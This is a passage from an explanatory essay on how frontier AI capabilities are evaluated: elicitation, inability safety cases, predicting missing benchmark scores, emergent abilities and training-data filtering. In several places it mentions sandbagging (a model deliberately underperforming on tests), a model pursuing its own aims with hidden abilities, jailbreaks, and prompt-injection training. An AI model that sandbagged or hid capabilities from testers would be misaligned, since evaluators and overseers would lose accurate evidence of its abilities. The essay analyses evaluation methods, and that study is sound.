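Refusals can also lower a score, which is why some developers test a helpful-only version. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish tests from both before and after they apply safety measures. The earlier tests show what someone could get from the model if the safeguards failed, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work. In the documents they compared, OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had reported dangerous capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without tests of the finished safeguards,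 while Google had published only tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards in place.

A small experiment by Bowen and colleagues shows why both are necessary. GPT-4o and o1 each answered between 70% and 75% of a set of chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. If they had tried only the dangerous requests, o1's low score could easily have passed for ignorance. (The researchers had no access to versions without safety measures, which is why they used the harmless questions as a substitute.)

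Test conditions should also match when a report compares two models. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for Astra. A reader should check whether Astra also ran without those safeguards.

### Whether tests can ever set an upper limit

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) argues that even if testers do all of this well and the model still fails, they can't state the most it could do. Nobody has a principled way to measure how hard testers tried, or to infer a model's upper limit from its failures. Apollo compares this to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Developers look for jailbreaks before a release and presumably conclude that the model resists them well, but users find new ones within hours or days. A small team with limited time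 may overlook capabilities in the same way.

Apollo concedes in a footnote that failing to find a capability is some evidence that the model lacks it, which is consistent with the earlier formula.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, consider the problem fundamental to any method that judges a model by its observed behaviour. Someone who uses a better harness or trains the model further may always succeed where the testers failed, as happened with Naptime. A model that lacks one part of a dangerous skill might also learn it from material in its prompt, so even failing on every part doesn't rule the skill out.

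Tests don't seem able to guarantee that no future technique will bring out some behaviour, but most decisions don't require that guarantee. A reply to Apollo's post on the forum LessWrong distinguishes such a guarantee, which would be close to a mathematical proof, from a forecast that gives a range for the model's capabilities. A developer could agree in advance not to release a model if the upper end of a 95% range crossed some threshold. The forecast could be wrong, but tests can provide evidence for it.

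Barnett and Thiergart also allow for an exception in principle. Testers can judge whether people could misuse a current model without finding everything it can do, as long as they are better than potential attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Access to fine-tuning and to models without safety training could give them that advantage if attackers can't steal the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers achieve this in practice.

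### The argument from inability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. A *safety case* is a structured argument of the kind used in nuclear energy and aviation, in which each broad claim rests on narrower claims and eventually on evidence. The template's central claim is that the model couldn't give attackers dangerous help even if it had no safeguards.

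The developer first specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices do on these tasks unaided. Finally, the developer tests the model and argues that it wouldn't raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues want developers to evaluate at least the easiest routes to serious harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help much with harder ones.

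The argument depends heavily on the premise that the testers drew out at least as much capability as the specified attacker could. Goemans and colleagues accept fairly limited elicitation if the attacker is unsophisticated. For the most capable attackers, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. Independent reviewers should then examine the record, including transcripts of individual runs. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly relates a model's results to the technical ability, subject knowledge and computing resources available to different attackers.

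Fine-tuning is important evidence of whether a low score shows the model's limit, because training on successful examples may reveal abilities that prompts don't. It also gives some protection against sandbagging. But the results depend on the examples used. A state intelligence service with a private database of software vulnerabilities might train the model on it and get more from the model than the developer did.

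The assumption that stand-in tasks reflect real-world ability can also fail. If a model could help with real attacks while doing badly at capture-the-flag exercises, even perfect elicitation on the exercises would prove little about the model's limit. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model performs poorly on, and suggest that outsiders check the selection.

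Developers use safety margins to cover improvements that testers didn't foresee. They set the threshold low enough that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous. A margin could conceivably cover the 28-point difference Starace found between harnesses, but no margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 0.05 to 1.00, so a conservative threshold can't make up for a bad test.

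Goemans and colleagues also make some assumptions without evidence. One is that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test would underestimate the model. Another is that the adequacy of the stand-in tasks depends only on the choice of tasks and the thresholds.

This argument is compatible with Apollo's, which concerns what a model can do under any circumstances, while the inability argument concerns what a particular kind of user can get it to do. The inability argument can be quite convincing when the user is a novice on a company's website, because the developer's experts have better tools, more computation and versions of the model that don't refuse. It is much weaker when the user is a state with its own experts and data, or when the model has public weights, which attackers can work on for as long as they like. An inability claim in a report should therefore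 specify the type of user, their access to the model and the date. Goemans and colleagues add that the developer should monitor for new kinds of attack after release and revise the case if any appear.

The argument also covers only misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart worry about a model that pursues its own aims and might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out. Testers who are better at elicitation than human attackers could still miss those abilities.

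### How companies explain their results

Few company reports in mid-2025 contained enough information to support an argument that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman mainly complained that companies didn't explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that its models couldn't yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and didn't explain what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published scores from six multiple-choice tests on weapons-related knowledge without a human score for comparison.

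His evidence of poor elicitation is a set of examples he admits are cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The best example is from part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, but METR had already got 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Even so, readers would have learned more about Sonnet 3.6 from a better test than from a comparison with Sonnet 3.7.

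In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported against the EU Code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several. Anthropic, for instance, mentioned tools, repeated attempts and helpful-only versions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI mentioned custom versions, harnesses and prompts for GPT-5 but didn't specify which evaluations used them. The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

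The 2026 cards address part of the criticism. OpenAI publishes thresholds for Astra's biology tests and describes some of the elicitation behind its scores, and Anthropic gives reasons for its judgement on Opus 5.5. This gives readers reasoning they can examine and dispute. But a score of 0.40 against a published threshold of 0.60, for example, is reassuring only if the developer gives a reason to think that danger begins near 0.60 and shows that better elicitation wouldn't have raised the score to the threshold.

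### Low scores in academic papers

When a model card gives no result for a capability, a reader may look for one in an academic paper. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. For each paper, it compared the strongest model tested with the best model available at the time of the test, using their scores on a general capability index.

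The median paper was 10.45 points behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index. The gap was growing by about four points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

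The missing settings are a more serious problem for anyone interpreting a failure. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode and had a readable full text, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Only 5.6% of those that tested a model capable of using tools stated whether it had access to any. The researchers estimate that about half of all abstracts drew their conclusion about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested.

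Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the experiments, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better harness. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. A negative result from an old model may well still hold, but before applying it to a current model, a reader would want someone to repeat the test with reasoning and tools switched on. Until then, the row should stay marked "not tested", with a note citing the paper.

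## Predicting an untested capability from reported scores

When a report marks a capability "not tested", its other scores still provide some evidence about that capability, because skills tend to improve together and a report usually contains dozens of scores. For example, a reader who knows a model's scores in graduate-level science and competition mathematics can make a decent guess at its programming score. That guess can help set *p* in the earlier formula, the probability assigned to a capability before anyone tests for it.

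If a developer has not run a test but others have published results for it, a reader can estimate how the new model would rank among theirs. The reader has nothing to calibrate an estimate against when nobody has run such a test on any model. Nearly all the research on score prediction deals with the first situation, although the second is more worrying.

### Why scores rise together

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They describe this pattern with *factor analysis*, which starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each test. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, from which one could roughly rebuild the whole table. For AI models and benchmarks, with a single factor, the idea is

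$$\text{score}_{mb} \approx \lambda_b F_m + \text{remainder}$$

*F* is model *m*'s level on the factor, and the loading *λ* is how strongly benchmark *b* depends on the factor. The remainder covers chance and effects specific to that benchmark. If the remainders are small, one number per model is nearly enough to reproduce every score. But a factor is only a summary of correlations and need not correspond to anything inside the model.

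David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and a single general factor explained 85% of the variance.

The meaning of the general factor is less clear. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it largely reflects model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to a still substantial 0.48.

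Developers of the strongest models rarely publish the models' sizes, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. It took data from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first of three factors explained 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the date trend lowered the share to 59.6%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true drop might be zero.

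If much of the general factor is just progress over time, it will be good at predicting that a 2026 model beats a 2024 model on a missing test, but less helpful to a company choosing between two models released in the same month.

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had already used such factors for forecasting in 2024. Earlier *scaling laws* predicted a model's performance from its size, training data and training computation. Ruan's team instead used a few numbers derived from standard benchmark scores and fitted curves to predict performance on harder tasks, including some in which the model acts over many steps. They called these relationships observational scaling laws. The method required a nearly complete table of standard scores, which developers of recent models seldom provide.

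A single factor also leaves out consistent differences between developers. Greg Burnham (2025) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that two components explained most of the variation in its benchmark data. The first was general capability. The second was high for models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. He named it "Claudiness" because this profile was common among Anthropic's Claude models.

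### The formula behind a capability index

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases, and it is gentler when the benchmark's questions vary more in difficulty.

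Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that brought the expected scores closest to the reported ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set one old benchmark of common-sense puzzles, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The public index uses a rescaled version of these numbers.)

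Suppose a model has a capability of 2 and its report omits a benchmark with difficulty 1.5 and slope 2. The model's expected score on that benchmark is *σ*(2 × 0.5), or 73%. If the developer had trained the model heavily on this kind of task, so that it performed there like a model with a capability of 3, it would score *σ*(2 × 1.5), or 95%. The index would not reflect the gain, because none of the reported benchmarks tests the skill.

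A specialised gain of 1 is very large, almost the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A gain of 0.25 would raise the score from 73% to only 82%. The effect also depends on how hard the missing benchmark is:

| Difficulty of the missing benchmark | Expected from the index | With a specialised gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% |

The third row is the worrying one, because a reader would expect the model to fail most of the time, but it would succeed half the time.

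The formula fits real scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its errors were partly systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than it predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

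Scores on new benchmarks are particularly hard to predict. When nearly every model scores close to zero, researchers can't tell from the data whether a benchmark is hard or extremely hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. Overestimating the difficulty makes the predicted scores too low, so if a new benchmark measures a dangerous capability, the prediction would understate it.

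### Filling in a missing score

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research present BenchPress, a method for estimating individual missing scores. They collected published results from launch posts, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards. After dropping models and benchmarks with too few results, they had a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23.3% of its cells filled.

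They first checked how many factors the table needed by hiding some of the known scores and trying to recover them. Two factors worked best, and they also explained more than 90% of the variation between models in parts of the table with no gaps. The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds because those parts were small. One had 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can't differ along more than five independent directions.

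The first factor was again general capability. The second had long-document tests and most coding tests at one end, and web research and competition mathematics tests at the other.

BenchPress fills in a missing score in four steps. It begins by converting each percentage *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. On the new scale, going from 90% to 99% is slightly further than going from 50% to 90%. This makes sense, because eliminating nine-tenths of the remaining errors is a big improvement. Next, it rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread. It then predicts each missing value as

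$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + a_m + c_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The first term is the average of all known values. The terms *a* and *c* are the amounts by which this model's average and this benchmark's average differ from it. The last two terms adjust for how well the model matches the benchmark. The *u* values describe the model's profile, and the *v* values describe the traits that raise scores on the benchmark. To find these values, the program holds the benchmark values fixed while it solves for the best model values, then does the reverse, and repeats. The final step converts the prediction back to a percentage.

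Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method by hiding half of each model's known scores. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

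Some predictions miss by much more than the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed ranges about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. For a prediction of 50%, that range runs from about 36% to 64%. If a developer's danger threshold is 60%, such a prediction can't show that the model is below it.

The study reports that five well-chosen benchmarks are enough to predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because the researchers counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error and chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the result. They acknowledge both points and don't present the figure as an estimate for new data.

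The other figure comes from a test on 27 models, in which the program learned only from models released earlier. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten, but known scores again counted as zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table, so revealing ten made nearly half its errors zero by definition. Its reported median of 0.5 points is therefore roughly the smallest error among the 11 scores the program had to predict.

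### Where score prediction fails

Some models were about 40 times harder to predict than others. Predictions were more accurate for models with many reported scores and at least one close peer, and when the table included other recent models. They were less accurate for weaker models and those without a reasoning mode. They were also less accurate for benchmarks that had results from few models, had widely spread scores, or were not closely tracked by any other benchmark.

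The typical benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match among the other benchmarks. The lowest such correlation was 0.62, for a suite of safety tests. That is plausible, since safety training can change what a model tends to do without changing its general ability much. Scores in mathematics and coding therefore can't be relied on to predict how often a model misbehaves.

Very high correlations can be misleading too. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlated at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web research, but only five models had scores on both. All five were strong models, and their order on any test mostly reflected their overall strength. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against inferring from this that the two skills are related.

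BenchPress estimates the score that developers and leaderboards would probably have reported, using their usual prompts and harnesses. If everyone tests a capability badly, the prediction will be as low as the published scores. Before Project Zero built its better harness, a prediction for GPT-4 Turbo from a table of buffer-overflow results would have been confident and badly wrong. Score prediction therefore can't show how much better a model would do with better elicitation, and a predicted score isn't an upper limit on the model's capability.

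Predicting a score can still help a reader notice when the reported one is unexpectedly low or high. If a report gives 5% on a test where similar models and related benchmarks suggest 40%, the cause may be poor elicitation or sandbagging. A score far above the prediction may come from specialised training or from test questions that leaked into the training data. A reader can't tell from the prediction alone which explanation is right, but can use it to identify which scores to ask about.

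### Capabilities that no benchmark varies along

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, compares a benchmark score to an X-ray, which is a flat picture of a solid body. Several X-rays from nearly the same angle add little to the first, and similarly a dozen correlated benchmarks contain much less than a dozen independent pieces of information. Wang measures this with a standard formula for effective dimensionality:

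$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

*k* is the number of benchmarks, and the *λ* values are the amounts of variation along each independent direction in the scores, not the loadings from earlier. For a set of twelve benchmarks, the formula would give 1 if they were all perfectly correlated and 12 if they were unrelated. Wang found 2.1 for one set of twelve across all models, and 4.8 among the better half of the models. For a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, the result was still only about 7.

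The difference between 2.1 and 4.8 matters to anyone reading a system card. Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. Scores correlate less among strong models, so a single index leaves out more of the differences between them.

Suppose two models have the same score on every published benchmark, but only one can control a robot arm. If no benchmark involves robots, no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two models. The robotics skill that Anthropic found in Fable 5.2 would have been hard to predict from benchmark scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say they haven't tested their method on robotics, audio or scientific simulators. More benchmarks of the usual kinds wouldn't help much, because their scores would vary in the same ways as the existing ones.

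Wang also made 500 random splits of the twelve benchmarks into six visible and six hidden ones. In 92% of the splits, a different model came first on the visible and hidden halves. This is less serious than it sounds because the leading models were nearly tied, so a tiny change could reorder them. The result is compatible with BenchPress's success at ranking models that differ by five points or more.

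The paper, a preprint by a single author, also calculates how much two models with matching scores could differ. I would be wary of those figures.

For one leaderboard, Wang's estimate of the distance between the two models' profiles is 21.2 units, but the theory places both profiles inside a ball of radius 5.05, so they can be at most 10.1 units apart. The argument about unseen directions doesn't depend on this estimate.

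### When two tests of the same scores disagree

Zhu tested whether a general index already covers the skills measured by four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tasks that use tools. Zhu got two different answers.

In the structural test, the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. A standard rule keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than expected from random data, and only one general factor did.

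The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. A single index, the simple average of those eleven, explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, which suggests that a single index discards useful information. Three factors predicted better with linear methods, which fitted best, but the single index predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

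The two tests can disagree because a second factor has to be large for the structural rule to keep it, particularly with only 96 configurations, while even a slight improvement can count in the prediction test. So the absence of a separate factor for cyberattacks, for example, wouldn't establish that a general index predicts cyberattack scores well.

Even the 77% is probably optimistic for a capability that nobody has tested. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data. Zhu didn't run the harder test of hiding all four at once, which would be closer to the situation of a reader whose report has no results for an entire field.

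### Sudden jumps in ability

All these methods assume that scores change fairly smoothly as models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes cases where this seemed false. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, smaller models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did much better. The paper calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

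Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each digit is right independently with probability *q*, the chance of a correct answer is *q*¹⁰. As *q* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, that chance rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the improvement looked much smoother.

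The index formula can produce a similar effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that pace, scores on a benchmark with a slope of 2 would take more than five years to rise from 5% to 95%. With a slope of 10, the same rise would take about 13 months, and a reader who saw only two annual reports might call it sudden.

This hasn't settled the dispute. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that jumps in performance gradually disappeared as they trained models more on the kind of task being tested. In 2025, Kearns still listed the conflicting accounts of emergence among the field's measurement problems.

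There is good evidence that the choice of metric can create or remove an apparent jump in capability. It is much less certain that anyone can predict when a real jump will happen, and a smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't prove that they could have. All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. An exploit that is 90% correct may do nothing, so a defender cares about the point at which the whole exploit works.

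A string of zeros is a poor basis for predicting the next model's score. Partial results, such as the number of steps completed in a cyberattack, are better. If these are improving while the final score remains at zero, the next model may score above zero.

### When to use an estimate

Estimating a missing benchmark score from other scores is reasonable when many models, including recent ones of similar strength, already have results on that benchmark, and the new model's report gives at least five or ten scores from varied tests. The test settings should be comparable. A score on a closely related benchmark helps if the correlation was measured on more than a handful of models. Under these conditions, a company choosing a coding assistant could sensibly skip an expensive test if one candidate's predicted score was 30 points ahead.

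A predicted score is useful only if its whole likely range falls on one side of the threshold that matters to the decision. For a single score, that range could easily extend 13 or 14 points in each direction. If the threshold is 60%, a prediction of 20% is useful evidence, but a prediction of 50% is a reason to run the test.

Estimates are unsuitable when the developer trained the model unusually hard on the skill or deliberately avoided training it for that skill, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and cyber tasks. They are also unsuitable for propensities, new benchmarks on which almost every model scores zero, and capabilities that have no benchmark. Similarity to an earlier model is also a weak basis for an estimate if the two were trained differently, although the EU Code lets developers rely on it under certain conditions.

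High and low estimates should also be treated differently when the capability is dangerous. The two writers who inferred that GPT-5.4 Pro would lead on a virology test had a good reason to ask OpenAI for a result. A low prediction would have been a much weaker reason not to ask, because the models most likely to break the pattern are those with an unusual strength that their other scores don't reflect. In either case, the table should still list the capability as "not tested" and give the estimate and its range in a separate column.

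## Predicting an untested capability from the description of training

Other scores help little in predicting a capability that no benchmark measures. But if a report described the training data, the amount of computation and the training method in enough detail, a reader could perhaps infer some untested abilities or gaps. For example, a model that never saw any Hungarian in training probably can't write a Hungarian poem.

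### What developers disclose about training

OpenAI's system card has one sentence on Astra's training data, which states that the company used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A paragraph on method then describes how OpenAI's reasoning models in general learn through reinforcement learning to think before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. That description would apply equally well to Astra's predecessor.

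Anthropic gives a little more detail in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The training data were a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates, filtered the data with classifiers, and then trained the model further to behave as a helpful assistant. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released two months later, in almost the same words, so a reader could not tell from the two descriptions which model was better at any task.

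Neither company's section on training gives the amount of computation used or the share of the data that came from particular fields, such as computer code or biology. In the training-data summary that the EU requires, OpenAI reports that Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words), the highest of the form's three ranges.

Some of the more useful remarks about training appear outside the cards' "Model Data and Training" section. Anthropic mentions Opus 5's lack of cyber training in the card's summary, for example. OpenAI explains in a section on robustness that it trained Astra against an automated attacker, which tries to slip malicious instructions into the material the model reads.

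Details of data filtering would be especially useful, because a filter might remove a whole subject from the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out and how much computation the filtering took, which makes it hard to compare how well filtering works for different dangers.

### Removing a subject from the training data

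The best evidence that training data can reveal a gap in a model's knowledge comes from researchers who controlled the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that might be relevant to biological weapons. All the models had the same architecture, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens.

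O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from these papers and checked them, producing a list of 6,178. The filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. It caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set but also flagged many harmless ones.

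In the "strong" version, the team discarded everything the filter flagged. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which had more science and more examples of following instructions. In the "weak" version, the team ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. To keep the total amount of training text the same, the team trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text more than once.

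To test the result, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test was flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all got the same 405 questions right without seeing the question text. The team dropped those 405. They also made a harder version that didn't list the options for the model, and scored it by which of the four answers the model rated most likely.

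| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat-related, options shown (868 questions) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Biothreat-related, options hidden (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, though their general scores barely changed. They still scored nine or ten points above guessing when the options were shown, possibly because a model can rule out some wrong answers without knowing the right one.

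Poor elicitation could have produced the same pattern if the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on another 98,764 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

### Whether the gap lasts

The team next tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the material and then received safeguards to suppress it. Suppressed knowledge seems to remain in the weights, where a little training can restore it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but it left the filtered models'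 biology scores unchanged.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run several thousand more. They think good training material would be harder to get, because the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the model as released and about attackers with modest resources, but not the broader claim that nobody could ever teach the model the subject.

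Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers used a language model to write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed certain facts from the training data, but the models had learned from the remaining text how to read a passage and answer questions about it. A filtered model with a search tool could find a missing fact and use it in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also use the search tool, so the model might not add much.

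These results may not generalize far. The models handled only text, and the team stopped training them while they were still fairly weak, when the unfiltered model could answer about half of the original WMDP questions. Current system cards describe far stronger models. The tests also measured knowledge of facts, which is only one part of making a weapon.

Filtering training data seems to work less well on behaviour than on scientific knowledge. Other teams removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of the documents, but need no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. This is still speculation, but it is a good reason not to treat a filter as evidence about a model's propensities.

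### Computation and particular skills

A second experiment lets us quantify how much one subject can lag behind the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

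The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computation. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, but they lost only a little in biology and nothing noticeable in less related subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers who filter, although the largest model tested was still small.

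These results help to explain why training computation is a better guide to a model's general level than to any one skill. A common estimate of the computation is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Nothing in the formula depends on what the tokens are about. Each of the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, with or without the filter. A reader who knew only that figure would correctly expect them to have similar general scores, and would have no way of knowing that some of them were missing part of biology.

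Scaling laws have the same limitation, because they usually predict the average error over all kinds of text. Suppose medicine makes up 1% of the text and a model's error is the same on every subject. If its error on medicine then doubles, the average rises by only 1%, which would be easy to overlook.

Gains in general ability can also improve a skill the developer didn't aim for. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skills to such gains, and the model beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in cyber tests. Someone who had read only that Opus 5 had no special cyber training could reasonably have guessed it would be weaker than Mythos 5, but would have been wrong to assume it hadn't improved on Opus 4.8.

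### Facts that no single document contains

A model can learn some of a subject from small traces of it in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, in 2019, on English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase, and that researchers could still get some basic French out of it. An honest description of the data as "English web pages" would have led a reader to conclude that the model knew no French.

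A model can also work out facts that its training data never states. Treutlein and colleagues showed this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five kinds of task. In one, the training examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Afterwards the model could state that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, because the evidence was in the training data and not in the prompt. In some cases fine-tuning worked even though the model failed when the same examples were in its prompt.

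A filter that checks one document at a time would find nothing to remove in such a case, because each distance is harmless. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related result, in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned from examples that never named it.

It isn't clear how much this matters for dangerous knowledge. The tasks in *Connecting the Dots* were artificial, with many examples bearing on one hidden fact, and Treutlein and colleagues called for more realistic ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models scored around chance when the answer options were hidden, so they had evidently not inferred much of the missing biology from the remaining data. But those models were small, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at this kind of inference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can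 emerge from harmless data that passed a developer's filter.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

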